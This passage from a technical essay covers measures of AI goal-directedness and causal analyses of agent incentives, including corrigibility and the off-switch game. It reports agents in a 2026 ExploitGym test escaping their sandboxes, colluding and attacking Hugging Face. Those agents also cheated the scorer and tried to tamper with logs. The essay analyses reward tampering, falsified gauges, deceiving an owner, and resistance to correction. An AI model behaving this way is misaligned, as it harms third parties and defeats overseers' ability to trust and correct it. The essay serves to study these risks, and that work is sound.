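I(S; D) = H(D) − H(D | S)

They are equal if the mouse takes every action equally often, because H(D) is then at its maximum. If the mouse prefers one action overall, MEG is higher.

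Now take a mouse that always goes left. Its move shares no information with the cheese's position, but its MEG depends on how often the cheese is on the left:

| Cheese on the left | MEG (nats) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0 |

When the cheese is always on the left, going left is the only optimal policy, and the mouse gets the maximum score without observing anything. If the cheese is on the left 80% of the time, a mouse that always goes left scores the same as the mouse in the paper's example, which does observe. Both get the cheese on 80% of runs, and the score in this simple problem depends only on how often the mouse gets the cheese.

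Mutual information can also be high when an agent isn't pursuing the goal we have in mind. Suppose a light comes on at random on one side, and the mouse follows it. The mouse's move has one bit of mutual information with the light, but the mouse gets the cheese only half the time, so its MEG toward cheese is 0. Its MEG toward being on the same side as the light is 0.69. A strong response to an observation is therefore evidence of some goal, though perhaps not the one we had in mind.

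Any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, since we can invent a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. The analyst has to pick outcomes in the world instead, and the score can be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing an outcome that the analyst left out.

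If we don't know an agent's utility function, we can search through many and keep the one that gives the highest MEG. The paper tests this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The agent always followed an optimal policy, but its MEG toward the official reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 nats as the goal area grew from one square to three, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. A larger goal area is easier to reach by chance, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The search gave scores between 32 and 36 for all four sizes, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the official one.

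An agent with a distant goal will also look goal-directed toward nearer outcomes. The paper proves that if a set of earlier outcomes d-separates the agent's decisions from a later outcome, the agent's MEG toward the earlier outcomes is at least as high as its MEG toward the later one. Suppose an investment program can affect its client's wealth next year only through the state of the account at the end of this month, and nothing else connects the two. If the program is steering next year's wealth, an evaluator can detect this from the state of the account at the end of the month.

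Like mutual information, MEG is limited to describing behaviour under the conditions in which we measured it. In the T-shaped maze, the same floor-following policy has a MEG toward the pill of 0.69 nats if the floor always matches, 0.37 if it matches 90% of the time and 0 if the floor is random. To find out whether the agent is pursuing the pill, we have to see what it does when those conditions change.

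### Would it adapt?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets prices to make a profit would set different ones if its customers became less sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. MEG would still give the rock a high score, because its size is what we would predict if it were trying to stop the water.

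Their mouse on the ice gets the cheese 70% of the time by always heading right. Suppose we make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. If it has a chance to learn this, it should head left to slide right. If we also move the cheese so it is usually on the left, the mouse should head right again.

Two more experiments show what the mouse is adapting for. In the first, its heading no longer affects where it ends up, so it has no reason to adapt and should stop. In the second, its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse should then stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The paper's algorithm uses results like these to label the heading as a decision and the cheese as a utility.

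This mouse observes nothing before it moves, and its heading is the same on every run, so the heading shares no information with any other variable. The mouse still passes the test because it responds to changes that last long enough for it to learn about them (pre-policy interventions). Goal-directed behaviour therefore requires a system to have received information about the consequences of its actions at some point, but not to respond to anything it sees during a run.

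The thermostat is the reverse case, because its action depends completely on the temperature but not at all on what the action does. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, and the room would get colder. The thermostat therefore fails the test. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

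They say the same about most policies that reinforcement learning produces. In the grass-and-sand experiment, the training process adapted to an unreliable floor, but agent A, which had already finished training, did not. We should study the trained agent's fixed rule to predict what a deployed system will do when its surroundings change, and the training process to predict what its successor will do.

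This distinction is less clear for language models. Their weights are usually fixed after training, but somebody can write in the prompt that the heater now cools. If a model then acts differently, we could say either that it adapted to a new problem or that it followed a fixed policy with one more observation.

MacDermott and colleagues turn this ambiguity into an objection. The test requires the analyst to separate ordinary variables from *mechanism variables*, which govern how the ordinary ones behave, but the theory doesn't define the difference. When the mouse can see the cheese, we can treat the cheese's position as an ordinary observation or as a mechanism that determines which move is rewarded. The algorithm finds an agent only under the second description, though the causal relationships are the same in both. The objection also suggests that responding to an observation and adapting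 to changed consequences can be the same behaviour if the observation is about what the actions will achieve, as the cheese's position is and the light is not.

Unlike the adaptation test, MEG avoids the distinction and gives a graded score. The adaptation test is better at ruling out accidental success, but it also fails in some cases. For example, if a human and a robot assistant share a utility function, the algorithm treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent.

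### What robust and general agents must know

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have a causal model of its environment to adapt optimally to a large class of changes in it. The agent is told about each change and must choose well without retraining, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. If the agent chooses optimally after every change in the class, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its utility.

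The proof works by looking for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the pill in the T-shaped maze is hidden, and is on the left with a probability p that the agent knows and we don't. We tell the agent that with probability r somebody has put the pill on the right, and has otherwise left it alone. The agent should go left as long as

(1 − r) · p > 1/2

If the agent switches from left to right at r = 0.375, we can work out that p is 0.8. An agent that never switched, or switched at a different r, would lose utility for some values of r.

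The same approach can reveal the direction of causal arrows. Suppose the agent sees only the floor, which matches the pill 90% of the time, and we tell it that somebody has switched the pill to the other arm. If the layout determines both the pill and the floor, the floor now usually indicates the wrong arm, and the agent should go right on sand. If the builder chooses the floor to match the pill, the floor still usually matches after the switch, and the agent should go left on sand as before. Logs of ordinary walks are the same in both mazes, so an agent that reacts correctly in each must have learnt the difference from something else.

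Real agents aren't optimal, but the theorem still holds approximately if their losses are small. The errors in the reconstructed model are then roughly proportional to the losses, though we may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose well after a change. The main limitation is that the theorem requires changes to every variable that influences the utility. The proofs also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a system makes predictions, although Richens and Everitt expect to be able to drop this assumption.

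Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Here the agent's actions do affect what happens next, and it can see the whole state. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then for any transition with probability P, we can recover an estimate from its policy with an error of at most

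√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 50%, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals of 51 steps. The same limit holds for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, if its goals can have 101 steps.

In this method, we ask the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. For example, we could ask the mouse on the original ice to make 100 moves and to commit at the start to either slipping at most k times or slipping more than k times. A good mouse will choose "at most k" when k is 25 or more and "more than k" when k is lower. We can then infer, without ever seeing it slip, that it slips about a quarter of the time.

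With n = 1, the formula gives no bound. This reflects a real difference, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model. Its choice shows at most which action is more likely to succeed, and both could be very likely or very unlikely to succeed. In their experiment, an agent in a random environment with 20 states failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but they could still recover an accurate model if the agent did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to less general agents.

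These results imply that the wider the range of circumstances in which a system reliably achieves its goals, the more its actions have to depend on information about those circumstances. They require success across many changes or many goals, which no constant rule can achieve if the best action varies among them. They correct an older slogan from cybernetics, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under that title in 1970, but the "model" it guarantees can be a rule that takes the same action in every state, such as always going left.

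These results don't show that the agent consults its model. The policy contains the information, in the sense that someone could extract it by questioning the agent at length, but the agent's behavior might come from a huge collection of separate habits.

### Is the goal in the system or in the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score like MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

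In one of their technical examples, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get it as any other, and they argue that every mouse would count as optimally pursuing it. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG handles both cases because it is 0 for any utility that the system's choices can't change. The black hole case is harder when we don't know the utility function. A mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for falling in from the left if our model records which side it fell in from, and 0 otherwise.

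Their more serious objection is about how finely we describe goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food or something yellow. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to keep it from other mice. We can separate any two of these with an experiment, for instance by offering yellow rubber, but further descriptions will always fit everything the mouse has done so far.

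The supporters of these measures already concede much of this. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables are in the model. But once the variables are fixed, anyone who measures the mouse's behaviour toward the cheese will get 0.19 nats. Two descriptions that agree about the past can also disagree about what will happen if we swap the cheese for rubber, and making the swap will show that at least one of them is wrong. The observer still has to choose which differences are worth testing, and for an AI system that will mostly depend on which ones could do harm.

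Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG treats the rest of the world as if it had no goals. If two mice compete for one cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. In practice, this severely limits measuring agents that deal with people or with each other, but as the paper acknowledges, it isn't evidence that the mice have no goals.

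To test whether looking inside the system avoids this problem, researchers trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learnt. The classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that goals have no distinctive signature in the weights, since different weights can implement the same goal. But the weights fully determine what a network does, and running it on a few examples would show which task it had learnt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that raw weights are a poor place to look for a network's goal than that the network contains no sign of it.

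They propose watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to the systems. They acknowledge that people will use AI systems in new ways that today's simulations don't anticipate. A measure of a system's goals would be most useful in those situations. They are also open to a milder view, that scores like MEG are useful as long as we remember the assumptions behind them.

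### Measurements on language models

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time might have a poor sense of smell or might not be very interested, and MEG is the same for both. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a system's performance with what it is capable of:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score given its capabilities − random score)

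If the mouse's nose is right only 80% of the time, the mouse is doing as well as it can and has a GD of 1. If its nose is perfect, its GD is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The researchers tested language models on a simulated set of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a single reading of an 8 cm block would be off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the tower task.

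Most of the models performed below their capabilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. More measurements would have raised its expected score, and the task had no penalty for taking them, so in this experiment a lack of goal-directedness showed up mainly as a failure to collect valuable observations.

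Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models may also have been pursuing other goals, since developers often train them to be brief. Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked similarly across four tasks, which they take as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not only of the test. However, all four tasks involved the same blocks. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

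Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could find its way through grids with walls. They first made changes that shouldn't matter, such as rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping the start with the goal, and found no significant difference in how well the model did.

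The experimenters then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. This is much like the adaptation test, because the experimenters changed what an action achieves and the model changed its behaviour. It could adapt with fixed weights because the map in its prompt showed whether there was a door.

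The model didn't adapt completely. In grids without the door, 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, while we would expect about 50% if it had no preference. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind this difference could be chance. We could describe the model as having a weak second goal of collecting keys, or as being unsure whether the key would matter, since the prompt explained what keys do. Stating in the prompt that the key is useless would help distinguish these two descriptions.

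Arghal and colleagues also studied the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on these activations and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that don't seem aimed at the goal may be sensible attempts to reach it based on a mistaken map. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, its activations contained more information about the map and its plans for several moves ahead, while afterwards they mainly contained information about its next move.

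A probe can find a map that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter can edit the map and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe such an experiment by Li and colleagues on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers edited the model's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match the edited position, even for positions outside its training data.

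## Incentives to observe and incentives to tamper

Many agents can act on their own observations, for example by moving a camera, cleaning its lens or taping a photograph over it. An observation that guides an agent's decisions can give the agent a reason to

- obtain the observation, if it doesn't have it yet
- make the observation more accurate
- change what the observation reports, whatever the truth is.

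The value of information predicts an agent's incentives to obtain and improve an observation. The agent has an incentive to falsify the observation only if the agent's utility depends on the report itself.

### A gauge that the agent can touch

Suppose the pill is equally likely to be in either arm of the maze and the agent can see neither the pill nor the floor. A covered gauge at the entrance points to the arm with the pill 80% of the time. Before it walks, the agent can remove the cover, repair the gauge so that it is always right, or jam the needle so that it always points left.

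The payoff has two versions. In one, the agent scores 1 for reaching the pill. In the other, the owner never looks inside the maze, and the agent scores 1 for entering the arm that the gauge points to.

| What the agent does first | Score if the pill counts | Score if the gauge counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncovers the gauge | 0.8 | 1 |
| Uncovers and repairs it | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves it covered and jams it | 0.5 | 1 |

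If the pill counts, the gauge's value of information is 0.3, so uncovering it is worth that much. Repairing it adds another 0.2, which is the value of seeing the pill to an agent that already sees the gauge. No improvement to the gauge could add more. Jamming the needle adds nothing, because a jammed needle carries no information about the pill. Strictly, the incentive is to make the gauge more informative, not necessarily more accurate, because an agent that knew the gauge always pointed to the wrong arm could use it as well as a perfect one.

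If the score depends on the gauge reading, an agent gains nothing by repairing the gauge and gains as much by jamming it as by looking at it. An agent that jams the needle and goes left always scores 1 but finds the pill only half the time. The gauge has a positive value of information in both versions, so we can't tell from that value alone whether an agent would gain by tampering.

### Value of control

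The *value of control* is the rise in the best achievable expected utility if the agent could choose how to set a variable:

VoC(X) = max EU(π, g) − max EU(π)

The first maximum is over all policies π and all rules g for setting X, and the second is over policies only. Everitt and colleagues quote a description of the value of control as the most a decision maker should pay a wizard to control the variable. If the pill counts and the agent can see the gauge, a wizard could raise the agent's score from 0.8 to 1 by making the gauge perfectly accurate or by always putting the pill on the left, so the gauge and the pill's position each have a value of control of 0.2.

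The graphical test has two steps:

1. Delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations.
2. Look for a directed path from X to a utility node.

Everitt and colleagues proved that this test is sound and complete for a single decision. Why control is valuable depends on whether the path runs through the decision or bypasses it. In the fitness tracker example, the path from the tracker's firmware to the user's fitness runs through the step count and the recommended calorie intake. Better firmware is valuable only because it would lead to a better-informed recommendation. The user's physical activity affects fitness directly, so controlling it would be valuable even if the recommendation stayed the same.

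A variable can be worth observing but not controlling, or the reverse. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so seeing them could improve the recommendation, but dirtying someone's clothes would not make them fitter. If the system already knows everything about the firmware, it gains nothing from learning about the firmware's designer, but a more skilful designer would have made a better tracker.

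### Instrumental control incentives

The value of control doesn't depend on whether the agent has any influence over the variable. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned on the first move, but it can't make that happen. A variable has an *instrumental control incentive* if the agent's decision can affect its utility by way of that variable. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some observations o and some alternative decision d such that

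E[U_(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U_(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if it kept its actual decision but X took the value X would have had under decision d.

Suppose an agent has left the gauge covered and will go left, and only has to decide whether to jam the needle. If the score depends on the gauge, the agent does best by jamming the needle, which scores 1. If we keep this decision but put the needle where it would have been without jamming, it points left only half the time and the expected score drops to 0.5. The gauge therefore has an instrumental control incentive. If the score depends on the pill, the expected score is 0.5 wherever the needle points, so there is no such incentive.

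The graphical test is to look for a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues proved that this test, too, is sound and complete for a single decision. As with response incentives, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at another. In Carey's example, someone opening a combination lock has no reason to set the second dial correctly if the first is wrong.

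### Two diagrams that differ by one arrow

To compare the two versions of the payoff, we can treat the agent's preparation of the gauge as the decision and its later turn as an ordinary variable. If the agent can see the gauge, both diagrams contain these arrows:

- pill → gauge and preparation → gauge
- gauge → turn and turn → payoff

If the pill counts, there is also an arrow pill → payoff. If the gauge counts, the extra arrow is gauge → payoff.

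| | The pill counts | The gauge counts |
|---|---|---|
| Paths from preparation to payoff | preparation → gauge → turn → payoff | The same, and preparation → gauge → payoff |
| Possible reason to control the gauge | To make it more informative | To change where it points |

The test permits an instrumental control incentive on the gauge in both diagrams, so a designer has to check which path creates it. If every path from the gauge to the payoff runs through the agent's later decisions, falsifying the gauge would only mislead the agent.

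The incentives are different on paths that run through other people's decisions. The owner in the earlier example opens the maze only if he expects to lose the pill on at most 60% of walks. If he knows that the agent can use a gauge that is right 80% of the time, he keeps the maze shut and the agent scores 0. If the agent made the gauge look broken to him but could still read it, it would score 0.8. The agent is pursuing the pill, not a reading, but it still has a reason to deceive the owner because its utility depends on what he concludes from the report.

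### Tampering with rewards

The designers of a reinforcement learning system usually want some result in the world, but they have to reward a measurement of it, just as the owner relies on the gauge. The system could gain by changing the measurement or the rule that converts measurements into rewards. Everitt and colleagues mention a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. An agent that discovered such a sequence could in principle give itself a high score without finishing the game.

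A diagram of the game as its designers intended it would have no arrow from the player's moves to the game's code, so the test for instrumental control incentives would have ruled out this kind of tampering. The value of control doesn't require such an arrow, so designers can use it to identify what to protect in case the agent has more influence than they expected.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter analysed reward tampering with causal influence diagrams in 2019. If an agent's utility is the reward its future reward rule gives, the diagram has a path from the agent's actions through the rule to its utility. One fix is to make the agent evaluate future outcomes with its current rule, which removes this path. Suppose the current rule gives a reward of 1 for each pill, and the agent could rewrite it to give 100 for standing still. Judged by the current rule, rewriting is a bad idea because the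 agent would then stand still and collect no pills.

The same reasoning gives the agent an incentive to stop its designers from correcting a mistaken rule, since a corrected agent would do less of what the current rule rewards. A variant avoids this by planning as if the rule will never change, but it also has no reason to protect the rule from damage. Both versions can still gain by tampering with their measurements. For example, if the current rule rewards entering the arm that the gauge points to, the agent can still get the reward by jamming the gauge.

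### Recommending posts

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses posts to show to a social media user. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests, so they reward it for clicks. They don't want it to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. The relevant arrows are:

- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks and influenced opinions → clicks

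The path posts → influenced opinions → clicks permits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The designers can't stop posts from influencing people, so Everitt and colleagues propose changing the objective to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The influenced opinions then have no arrow to the utility, so the system no longer has an incentive to control them.

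Suppose a user would initially click on 50% of calm posts and 40% of angry ones. A calm feed doesn't change the user's opinions, but an angry feed makes the user angrier, and the user then clicks on 70% of the angry posts.

| Feed | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 50% |
| Angry | 70% | 40% |

A system rewarded for actual clicks chooses the angry feed. That feed would have got only 40% if it had left the user's opinions unchanged, so the system gains by changing them. A system rewarded for predicted clicks chooses the calm feed.

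The repair works only under several conditions:

- The predictions must not include the effects of changed opinions. If designers train the model on people who have already seen months of angry posts, it will predict 70% for angry posts, and the system will show them. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on users who have each seen only one post, or using a model that assumes posts don't affect responses to one another.
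- The model must stay separate from the system's influence. If designers keep updating it with the user's latest clicks, the posts can change the opinions, the opinions can change the model, and the model determines the reward.
- Nothing else in the objective can act as a proxy for the user's opinions. Suppose the system also earns a reward for long visits, and the posts that prolong visits are the ones that make people angry. It will then choose much the same posts as a system that is trying to make people angry.

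In a later version of the repair, Carey rewards the system for the clicks the user would have given after seeing posts that don't change anyone's preferences. Nobody can observe these clicks, because the user saw other posts. Carey cites Micah Carroll and colleagues, who infer them from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour, but the inference requires assumptions about how preferences change.

### Ignoring an effect and preventing it

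*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies this kind of repair more generally, to *delicate* parts of the world, such as a user's opinions, that designers don't want an agent to use as a means to its goal. A *path-specific objective* leaves out the effects of a decision that pass through the delicate variable. The system evaluates each decision as if that variable would take a fixed baseline value, such as the opinions the user would have after an inert feed.

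This removes the incentive to control the variable, but the system may still influence it. Suppose the user would originally have clicked on 55% of angry posts instead of 40%. The angry feed would then get more clicks even from somebody whose opinions never change, so the repaired system chooses it, and the user still becomes angrier. Carey points out that path-specific objectives work only if the delicate variable is robust to unintentional influence, and regards when this holds as an open question.

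To cover such side effects, Carey defines *impact incentives*. These compare the value of a variable X under an optimal policy π with its value under a baseline policy π′. X has an impact incentive if every optimal policy satisfies

E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c

where δ measures the distance between the two values and c is a threshold. With the 55% figure and a calm feed as the baseline, the repaired system has an impact incentive on the user's opinions but no instrumental control incentive.

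The graph permits an impact incentive if X and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. X need not be on the path to the utility. So any variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes this one, but the reverse isn't true.

An *impact measure* can limit side effects by adding a penalty to the objective for moving a variable away from its baseline. The angry feed gains 5 percentage points in predicted clicks, so a penalty larger than that for changing the user's opinions would make the calm feed score higher. But the penalty makes the user's opinions part of the objective, which creates a new incentive to control them so that they stay near the baseline.

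Whether designers want this depends on their purpose. A path-specific objective lets users develop new interests on their own, while an impact measure could give the system a reason to prevent it. If other people are posting extremist material, designers may want the system to counteract that material's influence, but a path-specific objective gives the system no reason to do so. A penalty can also be easier to calculate. Designers can compare the spread of opinions among users who see the real feed with the spread among users who see inert posts, without working out what any individual would have thought.

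Whether an influence is a means or a side effect can depend on how an analyst draws the diagram. Carey describes a system that learns to predict the total reward from each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. If we treat the whole system as the agent and the reward as its utility, its influence on the next state is a means to more reward. If we treat only the part that picks the highest prediction as the agent, and the prediction as its utility, the same influence is a side effect. The system behaves identically either way, and its predictions may already include the benefits of a harmful influence. An analyst who finds no instrumental control incentive therefore has to check how the system learnt its predictions before concluding that the system is safe.

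### Answers that change the world or please the judge

A system that only answers questions can also have an incentive to influence the world. Suppose it earns a reward for correct predictions, and investors trust it. Its prediction that a company will go bankrupt might cause the bankruptcy and so make the answer correct. In the diagram, this is the path answer → world → reward.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a solution by Stuart Armstrong called a *counterfactual oracle*. After the system answers, its operators toss a biased coin. On heads, they read the answer but give a reward of 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and they later reward the system if the answer was correct. When people read the answer, the arrow from the world to the reward is missing, and when they don't, the arrow from the answer to the world is missing, so the system never has both the ability to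 influence events and a reason to do so.

This solution requires the operators to eventually learn the correct answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers questions about variables that the developers can't observe. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't reward an answer for matching the actual sunshine. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility, and the reward can depend only on what the evaluator can infer.

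Friedl and colleagues define an answer as *honest* if it is the one to which the system itself assigns the highest probability. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. Suppose a system has to say whether code is correct, and an engineer judges its answers. If the engineer regularly overlooks a certain kind of fault, the system can earn more reward by calling code with that fault correct than by reporting the fault. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally across the relevant range of conditions will be an evaluation simulator.

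Perfect evaluation during training doesn't guarantee honesty either. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, an honest system and an evaluation simulator give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only on faults too subtle for the engineer to detect. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.

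This theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It covers training methods that depend only on behaviour, so a method that also used information about the system's internal workings might be able to favour honest systems. The proof also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of very advanced systems.

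The diagrams also suggest a connection between dishonesty and tampering. An evaluation simulator aims at the evaluator's opinion, much as an agent in the maze might aim at the gauge. If the simulator can affect the evidence the evaluator sees, a path runs from its actions through the evidence to its reward, so it may have an incentive to falsify the evidence.

### Agents that studied their scorer

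Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, computer environments meant to isolate them, but they found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

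In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent several days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

A causal influence diagram in which utility depends on the scorer's verdict accounts for both kinds of behaviour. The agent benefits from information about the scorer because it helps the agent choose what to submit, and it has an incentive to control the logs if they affect the verdict. An agent that cared only about whether its solutions worked would have had little use for such information or control, so the incident is some evidence that the agents were pursuing a favourable verdict.

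But the diagram is based on the assumption that the agents were maximising something, and they may instead have been repeating habits from training, such as probing whatever checks their work. It also can't explain why so many of them cooperated or why they went as far as attacking another company. If the evaluators had drawn a diagram before the test, they would probably have left out arrows between the agents or from the agents to Hugging Face, because the sandboxes were supposed to prevent such contact. Even on that diagram, the scorer would have had a positive value of control, which was a reason to protect it in case the sandboxes failed.

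## Corrigibility as dependence on human instructions

When an operator tells an AI system to stop, the instruction is one more observation that may or may not affect what the system does. People want the system's behavior to depend on this instruction, so that it stops when told to, but they don't want the system to tamper with whether anyone gives the instruction.

Nate Soares and colleagues named this disposition *corrigibility* in 2015. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote their informal criteria, under which a corrigible system should

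- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they have broken
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Responding to instructions is only part of corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog prefers to eat the thing, but not once someone has told it to drop it. A dog that had learnt to eat such things where it couldn't hear commands would also have obeyed every command it heard.

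### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot has a plan. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has a utility of 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows how much the plan is worth to her.

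*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) uses a simple case in which the plan is good with probability p and bad otherwise. Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

| The robot | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for the human | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |

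Waiting gains the robot 0.4 over its next best option. The robot learns from the human's choice whether the plan is good, and the 0.4 is the value of that information in Howard's sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. They compare this result to the theorem that free information can't hurt.

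In general, if π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead with a plan worth U, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

In this example, waiting is better for the robot only if the human's choice depends on what the plan is worth. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth only 0.1, and the robot would do better to act.

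The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the plan is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting is worth 0.99, a gain of 0.01. But if the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.94, which is 0.04 less than acting. In general, if the plan is good with probability p of at least one half and the human is wrong with probability e, the gain is 1 − p − e, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess.

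| Probability that the plan is good | Gain if the human never errs | Gain if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

In the last row, waiting for the human's answer lowers the robot's expected payoff even though the answer is free. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent hears the information and then decides for itself, because a robot that waits lets the human decide. If the robot could hear her answer and still overrule her, a "no" would lower the probability that the plan is good from 99% to only about 84%, so the robot would go ahead anyway. Her answer is therefore worth 0 to this robot as information, and obeying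 it lowers its expected payoff by 0.04. The value of information gives a robot a reason to listen to people, but a reason to obey them only when what they say would change its decision.

A more realistic human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If she errs 5% of the time when the plan is worth +1 or −1, she errs only about 0.3% of the time when it is worth +2 or −2, and a robot that is 99% confident gains by waiting again. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

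Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(the human overrides the robot's best guess)

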